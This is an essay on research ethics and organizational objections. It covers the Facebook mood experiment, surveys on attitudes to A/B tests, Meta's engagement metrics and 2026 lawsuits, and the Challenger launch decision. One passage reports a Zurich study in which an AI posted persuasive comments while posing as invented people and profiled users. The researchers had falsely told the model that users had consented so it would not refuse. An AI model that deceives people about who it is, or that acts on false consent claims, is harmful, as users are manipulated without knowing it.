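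In July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief responded with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). He wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules. The journal did not retract the paper. Retraction Watch, which reports on problems in published research, found the notice "a bit difficult to parse", since approval from a review board seemed to be a condition of publishing in the journal.

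In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (The Laboratorium, 2015), Grimmelmann calls the underlying danger "IRB laundering": a university that must follow the rules can hand enough of the work to a company exempt from them that neither has to ask for consent. A milder version is still possible. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* (2024) used Facebook's own testing system to compare advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination in six countries. A University of Texas board let the study proceed without consent because the researchers would see only aggregate statistics. The advertisements were probably harmless, but restricting what data researchers see doesn't limit what an experiment does to users.

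### Consent and harm

After Kramer posted an explanation on Facebook, some users replied that they had depression and worried about what such experiments might do to them. Their objection was predictive, and better data could have answered it. For example, Facebook could have surveyed a sample of users about their mood, or left out users who had shown signs of distress.

Critics objected in principle that Facebook had made people research subjects without asking them. Facebook's defenders pointed out that only software had read the posts. According to Gizmodo's *Researcher* (2014), Grimmelmann replied that nobody would call a drug trial harmless just because only a computer knew who had received the placebo. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, which examined a selection of the reactions, found that defenders weighed costs against benefits, while critics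 questioned the researchers' right to make people subjects at all.

The charge of deception was weaker against Facebook than against the dating site OkCupid. Facebook hid posts but didn't tell users anything false, while OkCupid admitted that same summer that it had told some pairs of users they were good matches when its algorithm predicted otherwise.

The federal rules let a review board waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, and if the researchers tell people afterwards where appropriate. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* that many boards would have granted a waiver here. He admits that boards differ and that most would have insisted on some kind of debriefing, which Facebook didn't provide. Chiong (2014), in *Informed consent in social media research*,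 is less sure, and notes that the researchers never asked for a waiver.

A board could also have asked whether researchers needed to alter anybody's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which Kramer also worked on, used the weather instead. Rain changed the emotional tone of people's posts, and also the tone of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) studied Twitter users without changing what they saw. Both methods need more assumptions than a randomized experiment, so altering the feeds had a real scientific benefit. A board would have had to judge whether that benefit justified skipping consent.

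### The case for testing on users

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, has made the best case for such experiments. Suppose an employer suspects that workers would save more for retirement if a letter told them how much colleagues of their age were saving. Hardly anybody would complain if she sent everyone that letter, or kept sending everyone the old one. But if she sends each version to a randomly chosen half of the workers to find out which works, people accuse her of experimenting on her staff, even though either letter would have been acceptable to send to everyone. Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, calls this reaction the "A/B illusion", and thinks the untested policy is usually worse, because its effects are unknown and nobody consented to it either.

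The argument applies to Facebook better than one might expect. The News Feed was already affecting users' emotions in unknown ways. Some studies suggested that friends' happy posts made users feel inadequate, others that friends' sad posts depressed them, and others that neither had much effect. Only Facebook could run an experiment large enough to settle the question, and telling users about it would have biased the results. Kramer said afterwards that the team had wanted to investigate the worry about happy posts. Meyer thought a company would be shirking its responsibility if it ignored such evidence of possible harm.

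Meyer limits this argument. The test must be low-risk, and it must study how a product affects the people who use it, not an unrelated scientific question or how to get more money out of them. Asking for consent must ruin the result, not merely be inconvenient. She thinks a company should stop some practices, such as ranking posts to swing an election, rather than test them. She also favors independent review before an experiment and debriefing afterwards, and thinks the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have done both.

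Facebook's motives don't fit these limits neatly. Kramer also said the team worried about engagement, since friends' negativity might lead people to avoid visiting Facebook. The retirement example works because both letters are unobjectionable, but it's less clear that users would have accepted a policy of hiding their friends' good news from everyone.

### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

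Meyer later tested whether people have the inconsistent reaction she described. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) report 16 studies with 5,873 participants in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that he printed the precautions on doctors' badges, others that he put them on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Health care workers showed the same pattern.

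In the four studies where the researchers analyzed people's explanations, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about the lack of consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy did, although the policies didn't involve consent either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn found a simpler explanation for many of these results. In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), they imagine a host who serves everyone a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of the guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30%, but choosing between them at random is a problem for 60%. None of those guests needs to dislike experiments. The percentages from seven of Meyer's scenarios fit this explanation well:

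| Scenario | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | A and B added together | Objected to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
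| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

If nobody objected to both policies, the explanation would predict that the percentage of people objecting to the experiment would equal the sum of the percentages objecting to each policy. Objections to the experiment exceeded that sum only once, by 0.3 percentage points. But each participant had rated only one option, so the critics had to estimate how often the same person would dislike both policies. Using new data from 99 people, they estimated that people would give whichever policy they found less acceptable an average score of 3.44, while the experiments scored 3.48.

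They separately criticized the hospital scenario, arguing that a director who knows two ways to prevent deaths and gives each patient only one, for no stated reason, might deserve the low rating. In their own six studies, reported in *Critical Condition* (2019), they found that people judge a corporate experiment by its least acceptable version. People accepted an experiment if they found every version acceptable, even when it involved deception or lacked consent.

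Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) settled part of the dispute in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by asking 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. The exception was self-driving cars, one of the scenarios the critics had preferred. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment while accepting both policies. Opinion was more divided than the averages suggest, since 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option but 37% ranked it as the best.

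Some people object even to harmless experiments, perhaps a quarter of them in scenarios like these, and a manager who receives such a complaint can fairly ask whether the objector would mind if everybody got version B. But a dislike of experiments doesn't fully explain the anger at Facebook and OkCupid. Dietvorst and his colleagues point out that lying to customers about their matches would be objectionable as a policy too. A company could check for this problem before a test by asking whether it would be willing to give each version to every user and say so publicly.

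These surveys also can't settle whether consent is owed. A user who minds hasn't agreed just because most users don't mind. Grimmelmann and Henry cite a survey in which 57% of people who had heard of the Facebook study said they wouldn't want someone they cared about to be in it. Many of them had probably heard of it through hostile news stories, but even a much lower figure would mean Facebook had enrolled many people who would have refused.

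### What Grimmelmann wanted

In *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering*, Grimmelmann (2014) says that companies can keep experimenting but must do so ethically, with informed consent and a review board. He and Henry also argued that Maryland law already required this, because a 2002 statute there requires researchers to obtain consent. Techdirt replied in *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* that this reading could make very basic product changes illegal in many industries. That is a serious problem for the legal claim, since a website that tests two button colors on its visitors hardly wrongs them and would gain nothing from a board's review.

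The letter to the FTC is more moderate. Under its proposal, Facebook could skip consent wherever a university could, including when asking would ruin the results, as long as it met the same conditions, such as debriefing. Meyer accepts nearly all of this and differs mainly in her starting point. Grimmelmann assumes that a company needs consent unless it can justify an exception, while Meyer thinks a low-risk test deserves no more suspicion than an untested change. She also doubts that companies should simply copy university boards, which sometimes block valuable research and almost never check whether researchers follow the approved plan.

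Chiong points out that a company that tests how to manipulate emotions for profit and keeps the results to itself faces much less scrutiny than one that publishes, even though its users probably run a greater risk and the public learns nothing. Yarkoni similarly warned that critics would be punishing one of the few companies that published its experiments.

### Facebook's internal review

During the outcry, Facebook said it had improved its review process since 2012. A panel drawn from 50 internal experts, in fields such as privacy and data security, now reviewed research that went beyond routine product testing. Jackman and Kanerva, who both worked at Facebook, described the process more fully in *Evolving the IRB* (2016). They argued that existing ethical guidelines for research don't always fit companies, which should develop their own review processes.

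Under the process they describe, employees receive training and then submit a proposal to a manager who knows the research area. The manager can approve it or send it to a standing group of five. All five were Facebook employees, with expertise in areas such as law, ethics, policy and communications, and they could consult outsiders. The reviewers consider the benefits of the research, its possible harms, the protection of people's data, and whether it is consistent with what people expect, a criterion that at least allows them to consider objections about consent.

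But no member of the standing group was independent of the company. University boards need their outside member because, as Meyer puts it, researchers can't judge their own projects disinterestedly, "not because they're bad people but because they're people". Grimmelmann and Henry had asked for representatives of Facebook's users and for rejections that management couldn't overturn. A communications expert in the group may well foresee that a study will cause outrage, but may respond by advising the company not to publish it.

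Facebook doesn't seem to have disclosed how many proposals the group rejected or changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it made much difference. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on social research, reports a suspicion that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them. The review also had a large gap if it excluded routine product testing, because changing how posts are ranked can affect far more people than an academic study. Meyer suggested an experiment comparing several kinds of company review board, though she didn't expect anyone to run it.

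### AI-written comments on r/changemyview

An ethics committee raised concerns about a University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI to write comments there without telling the users or the volunteer moderators, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, there were more than a thousand comments, some written as invented people, including a trauma counselor and a survivor of sexual assault. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the system also tried to infer personal details about the users it answered so that it could tailor its arguments.

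The researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that users had given informed consent, iAfrica reports, presumably so that it wouldn't refuse. In a draft paper, they wrote that its comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often people marked their view as changed. That figure reflects both the quality of the arguments and any authority the invented identities added.

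The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024 and called this part "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't legally binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) found that the researchers hadn't followed it.

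After the moderators told users about the experiment in late April 2025, the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, they said they had wanted to explore the threat from persuasive AI and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The threat is real, and people who know they are talking to a machine may respond differently. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, rejected the idea of weighing the study's benefits against its risks. She said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service to the researchers, so people must be told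 about the risks even when they are low.

Meyer's defense of A/B tests does little to justify the Zurich researchers' experiment. Facebook varied a feed it already controlled, but the researchers had no authority to post AI comments to anyone on the forum, let alone to everyone. They were also studying persuasion in general, not checking whether a service was good for its users.

The university at first stood by its approval, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and within days the researchers decided not to publish. Nothing new had come out about the risks to users in the meantime, so the publicity and the legal threat probably mattered more than the ethical argument.

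The university also promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before an experiment began. Under that procedure, the moderators of r/changemyview could have refused. If the committee's original advice had been binding, it would have had much the same effect, because researchers can't secretly post AI comments while obeying a ban on undisclosed AI.

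## Engagement-optimized products in company documents and court records

Companies usually settle disputes over their own products in private, but some disputes at Meta (Facebook until 2021) have become public. Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave The Wall Street Journal thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021, and lawyers suing the company have since obtained many more. Several of these documents record disputes in which a product did well on an engagement metric but employees objected that it would hurt people.

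### How a feed ranks posts

When a user opens Facebook, software gathers the posts it could show her. For each one, it predicts how likely she is to like, comment on or share it, based on what she and similar users have done before. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and puts the post with the highest total first. The company chooses the weights, so it decides how much a comment counts relative to a like.

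Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 30. One post explains how to claim a refund on an energy bill, and another demands a ban on cyclists in the town center.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score | Readers who would call it worth their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund advice | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 70% |
| Attack on cyclists | 4% | 6% | 0.04 + 1.80 = 1.84 | 25% |

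The post attacking cyclists ranks first by a wide margin, although most of its comments are from furious cyclists. Different weights could change the order, but more accurate predictions wouldn't, because the cyclists really will comment. The post with refund advice would rank first if a comment counted for less than 3.2 likes. It would also rank first, very narrowly, if the software predicted which posts readers would call worth their time and gave that prediction a weight of 3. A company can therefore favor less angry posts without anyone reading them or judging their politics.

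### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He said research suggested that connecting with people one cares about is good for well-being, while passively reading or watching may not be. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, The Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes the resulting metric. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how the people knew each other. Company documents also suggest a commercial motive, since comments and other interactions had been declining and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

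Facebook had created a metric to address an ethical concern about passive, unhappy users, but a long quarrel between strangers scored about the same as a long conversation between sisters. Company researchers warned that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe also complained. One in Poland told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half.

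In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took several proposals to Zuckerberg. One would have removed a boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of users would reshare. Facebook had already removed it for posts about health and civic matters, after finding in early tests that this reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if it reduced engagement. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," Stepanov wrote to colleagues, referring to the new metric, meaningful social interactions.

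So a metric that Facebook had introduced for users' well-being became a reason to reject a change meant to protect them. This looks like surrogation, although Zuckerberg may have believed that fewer interactions would leave users worse off, or he may have been thinking of revenue. Haugen told a Senate committee in 2021 that at Facebook "the metrics make the decision", but Stepanov's note suggests that Zuckerberg made this decision himself and gave the metric as his reason.

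Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any ranking formula, and that the company has a team that tracks down such problems. Facebook also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Some evidence supports the company on this. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* describes experiments from 2020 that changed users' feeds. Removing reshared posts greatly reduced the political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, which fits the researchers' warning. People also clicked and reacted less, but they became no less hostile to the other side and no less extreme on the issues.

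These experiments couldn't test the Polish party's complaint. They changed what some users saw for a few months, while parties and publishers went on writing for everyone else's feeds. If a ranking formula rewards angry posts, much of the damage may come from politicians who learn to write them. An A/B test that randomizes readers won't detect that damage because both groups read the same politicians.

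Sometimes the trade-off that companies feared between reducing harm and keeping users active did not exist. In The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus (2021) describe the dispute over Facebook's angry-face reaction, which for a time counted as much as five likes. Staff had warned early on that this could favor controversial posts, and by 2019 Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

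### Posts that users called bad for the world

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a more direct remedy that Facebook's engineers and data scientists tested. The company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and posts that reached many people were more likely to be called bad. The team then trained software to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts lower in the feed.

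The first version of the software worked, but people opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of these visits, which the company calls "sessions". "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its summary, so it tried a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than under the first version, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved it.

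A weaker penalty can leave the attack on cyclists in first place. The software can move the attack below the refund advice by cutting the attack's score by 80%, from 1.84 to 0.37, but a 20% cut only lowers the score to 1.47, which is still the highest.

The objectors in this case had already measured the problem, as people usually ask objectors to do. They had a survey, a working prediction and a randomized test, but the stronger version was still dropped because it reduced sessions. Quantification fixation can't explain this, since both considerations were expressed as numbers. Facebook's managers, or the team on their behalf, had given one number priority over the other. The summary doesn't record an executive rejecting the stronger version. The team seems to have known that a fall in sessions would be a problem and redesigned the change itself, so nobody had to overrule an objection.

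Sessions are a defensible metric. They are close to the visits per user that Kohavi and Longbotham recommend counting, so the fall may mean that the stronger version had made Facebook worse for its users. Some people may also have called a post bad for the world because they disliked its politics. But people also come back to see who has replied to them in an argument, and may later regret it. Facebook could have tried to tell these explanations apart by asking users in each group whether their time had been well spent, and by running the test for several months. After YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, its watch time recovered within three months.

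Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told Roose and colleagues that no News Feed change is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That may be true, but it doesn't contradict the summary, because a metric can be decisive even when people consider other factors. Osborne also said the employees who had spoken to the reporters had no decision-making authority.

Of two other proposals, one would have told users when they had interacted with false news, and the other would have demoted posts that attract floods of hateful comments. According to people familiar with the discussions, policy executives blocked the first and limited the second because they would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this. He said the notices had worked less well than the company hoped, and that demoting pages for hateful comments would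 punish publishers for what their followers wrote and let opponents sabotage a page by flooding it with abuse. His argument against demoting pages is a good one, and it is missing from the objectors' account.

### When Facebook accepted less engagement

Zuckerberg has sometimes accepted a loss of engagement. At the end of January 2018, he announced that Facebook had begun showing fewer viral videos, and that this and other changes had cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day. That was roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. When Haugen's documents came out, he cited this decision as evidence that the company didn't put profit ahead of people. It is fairly good evidence, because he had said beforehand that he expected time spent to fall, and he told investors when it did. He presumably also hoped that users would eventually stay longer if they felt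 better about their visits.

In a second case, false claims about the vote were spreading after the November 2020 presidential election, and employees proposed giving more weight to a secret score that Facebook assigns to publishers for the quality of their journalism. Zuckerberg agreed within days, without knowing how the change would affect the time people spent on Facebook. Roose and colleagues report that large news organizations became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said that Facebook had always meant it to be temporary.

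In both cases, Zuckerberg was persuaded that the loss was worth it. He controls a majority of the company's shareholder votes, so other shareholders could hardly overrule him. A team several levels below him that wanted to give up sessions had to justify every lost session to people whose job was to protect session numbers.

### Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

Some Instagram filters alter a person's face on camera, for example by making the lips fuller or the nose smaller. In October 2019, the company banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery while it worked out a policy. Margaret Gould Stewart, then a vice president for product design, wanted to keep the ban. According to a complaint that state attorneys general filed in 2023, outside experts the company consulted generally thought the filters were a cause for concern, especially for teenage girls.

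The arguments for allowing the filters were demand for them and the app's growth. In February 2026, lawyers showed a Los Angeles jury emails about the options. One executive worried that a broad ban would make Instagram less competitive in Asia. Policy and well-being staff wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, preferred to allow the filters but not recommend them. One email described this option as a notable risk to well-being with less effect on growth. Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, warned that people would rightly accuse the company of putting growth before responsibility.

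Zuckerberg made the decision in April 2020, writing, according to the states, that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" suggesting they were harmful. Stewart replied that she would support the decision but wanted to say for the record that she thought it was the wrong one, given the risks.

At the trial, Zuckerberg defended his choice as a matter of free expression, and Mosseri testified that he had been trying to balance all the considerations. Meta had said in 2023 that every major platform and smartphone camera offers filters, and that it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery and labels images made with a filter.

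Stewart was predicting harm, so asking for data was reasonable. Experts' concern about a filter doesn't prove that it makes anyone ill. But "no data" is reassuring only if someone has looked for harm in a way that would probably have found it. Some staff wanted to keep the ban while they gathered data, which was a better response to the uncertainty, though it would have restricted people's choices without proof that those choices hurt them.

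The free-expression argument is also much stronger for a 30-year-old woman than for a 13-year-old girl. Meta could have allowed the filters for adults and kept the ban for minors. Its August 2026 settlement with the states requires roughly that. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a ban on cosmetic-procedure filters for users under 18 among the terms.

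### The study of people who stopped using Facebook

In 2020, Meta's scientists collected some data on harm through Project Mercury, a study with the survey firm Nielsen in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. The results became public through a lawsuit by US school districts, whose lawyers obtained internal Meta documents. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the people who stopped said they felt less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts say that Meta then stopped further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. But according to Carrier Management (2025), a staff member privately insisted that the conclusions were valid. The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew.

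Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different account, according to Fast Company. He said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects" and implied that this flaw, rather than the result, had disappointed the company. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it, and may then report feeling better. Drug trials address this problem by giving some patients a placebo, but a study of quitting Facebook can't do the same because participants know whether they have quit.

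The flaw affects nearly every study of this kind, including two larger experiments that Meta staff helped to run before the 2020 election. In those experiments, people who left Facebook for six weeks reported an improvement in their emotional state of 0.060 standard deviations, compared with people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the figure was 0.041. An improvement of 0.060 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. These results suggest that leaving helps slightly on average, though perhaps much more for a minority.

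A company that suspects participants' expectations influenced a study's results can improve the study. Meta could have asked participants beforehand how they expected to feel, then checked whether those who expected no change also felt better. Managers should ask whether they would have raised the same doubt if people had felt worse without Facebook. If Meta's scientists had written down before the study what result would convince them, it would be much easier to tell whether the company stopped the research because the method was weak or because it disliked the answer.

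### The trials of 2026

Thousands of people, school districts and governments have sued social media companies for harming young users. The first case to reach a jury ended in March 2026, when Los Angeles jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

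No second verdict followed in Los Angeles. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. In another case, two teenagers blamed the apps for depression and eating disorders, and the trial reached jury selection in late October. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled by the end of that week, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026) reports that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled on November 2. The first school district chosen for trial had also settled with all the companies.

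In a separate suit brought by New Mexico, a jury in March ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties after finding that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it had learned about the sexual exploitation of minors on its apps. In August, a judge added $567 million to address the harm, including $420 million for treatment, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The judge compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution, as PBS NewsHour's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) describes, and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. The comparison suits engagement metrics because a factory's accounts can also look excellent while its smoke harms the neighbors. Meta told Fox Business that it works hard to keep people safe and would appeal.

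Meta's $17 billion settlement of August 2026 concerns harm to young users. Attorneys general alleged that Meta designed features to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and misled the public about the risks. Their trial began in Oakland on August 18. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Mosseri had started defending Meta's record on the stand when the deal ended the trial, before Zuckerberg could testify. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved it the same day for the 29 states in her case. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

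Under the settlement, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees otherwise. Meta must also hide like counts from them and offer them a feed that isn't personalized. If other large platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its rivals adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The terms that depend on other platforms address a difficulty with objections to engagement, since a company that limits its own app may only send teenagers to a competitor's.

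Critics doubt some of the remedies. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University said that few users will choose the alternative feed because few people change their default settings. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that checking ages will require Meta to collect more data on everyone.

In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found in September that Facebook had misled users about how it handled their personal data, and a judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta says it will appeal that judgment too.

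### Documents that opponents chose

Internal documents are good evidence of whether someone gave a warning, who received it and what reason the recipients gave for their decision. The filter emails establish that Zuckerberg received Stewart's objection and overruled it. Without them, outsiders couldn't have known whether anyone had objected.

Leaked documents and court filings are poor evidence of how often Meta ignores its staff. Haugen copied what alarmed her, and lawyers search the company's files for whatever will help their clients. Neither has much use for a memo about a problem that an employee raised and the company fixed. The school districts' *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) is a typical source. It argues that the districts have enough evidence for a trial, and their lawyers had no reason to include memos that made Meta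 look careful. In February 2026, the judge let the first district's case go ahead because a jury could reasonably side with the district, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The employees who wrote the warnings may not have been typical either, although concern was widespread. Roose and colleagues saw a staff survey from November 2020 in which about half of Facebook's employees thought the company had a positive effect on the world, down from about three-quarters earlier that year.

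A trial corrects some of this bias, because the company can put its own documents and witnesses before the jury. But the jurors in Los Angeles decided only whether two companies had been negligent toward one young woman, not whether the 2018 ranking change was a mistake. A settlement removes the correction. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, told Jackson that Meta had settled partly to avoid more damaging evidence becoming public. That is plausible, but the public also won't hear any evidence Meta had in its favor.

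These lawsuits can also discourage companies from studying harm. The school districts could quote Project Mercury only because Meta had run it. A rival that never asked its users how they felt would have had no such study to hand over, so a legal adviser might reasonably conclude that it's safer not to do the research. Courts and regulators could weaken this incentive by requiring large platforms to study harm and publish the results.

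## Field studies of how objections are heard inside organizations

An official inquiry can question everyone involved in a decision, whereas lawyers choose which company documents a court sees. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission investigating the accident took testimony from both engineers who had tried to stop the launch and managers who had gone ahead with it. By contrast, researchers who study ethics staff at technology companies have heard mostly from the people who objected.

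### The night before the Challenger launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. At ignition, pressure inside the rocket opened each joint slightly, and the first ring had to fill the gap within a fraction of a second to hold back the hot gas. A second ring was a backup, but engineers trusted it only for about the first 170 milliseconds.

The forecast for launch time on January 28 was about 26°F. The rings had never been colder than 53°F at a launch, and on that flight hot gas had got past the main ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, thought cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. He compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting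 until the rings were at least 53°F.

Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the recommendation. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the launch would be "away from goodness" compared with earlier flights.

He did have some numbers. In 1985, Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to mimic how the joint opens at ignition. At 100°F, the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F, it still hadn't regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. But nobody had turned these results into a probability that a joint would fail in flight.

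The managers also had data, and their case had some merit. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, cited two tests in which a full-size ring had worked at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Thiokol had also cut pieces out of rings and found that the rings still sealed with more than twice the worst damage seen in these joints in flight. Gas had leaked past a ring on a 75°F launch as well, which suggested that cold wasn't to blame. NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints, and Mulloy objected to creating one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said that with a 53°F limit, the shuttle might not fly until April.

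George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but that he wouldn't go against it. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour after leaving the call, Thiokol's managers returned and recommended launching.

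Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved it. If the engineers had proved that all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because five held.

Boisjoly's objection was a prediction about safety, and everyone on the call would have agreed that losing the crew was a disaster. Ethical objections often lack that agreement. But his warning got the same response as many ethical objections, a request for numbers and then a decision for the side that had more of them. Someone could also have objected on principle that the astronauts hadn't been told about the risk, which would have been a fair complaint even if the rings had held. John Young, the head of the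 astronaut office, later called the part "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

### The flights missing from the comparison

Someone who looks only at the days when the milk went sour can't learn whether heat spoils milk, because the cool days with fresh milk are missing. The managers made a similar mistake on the night before the launch. They compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage:

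| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the investigators chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

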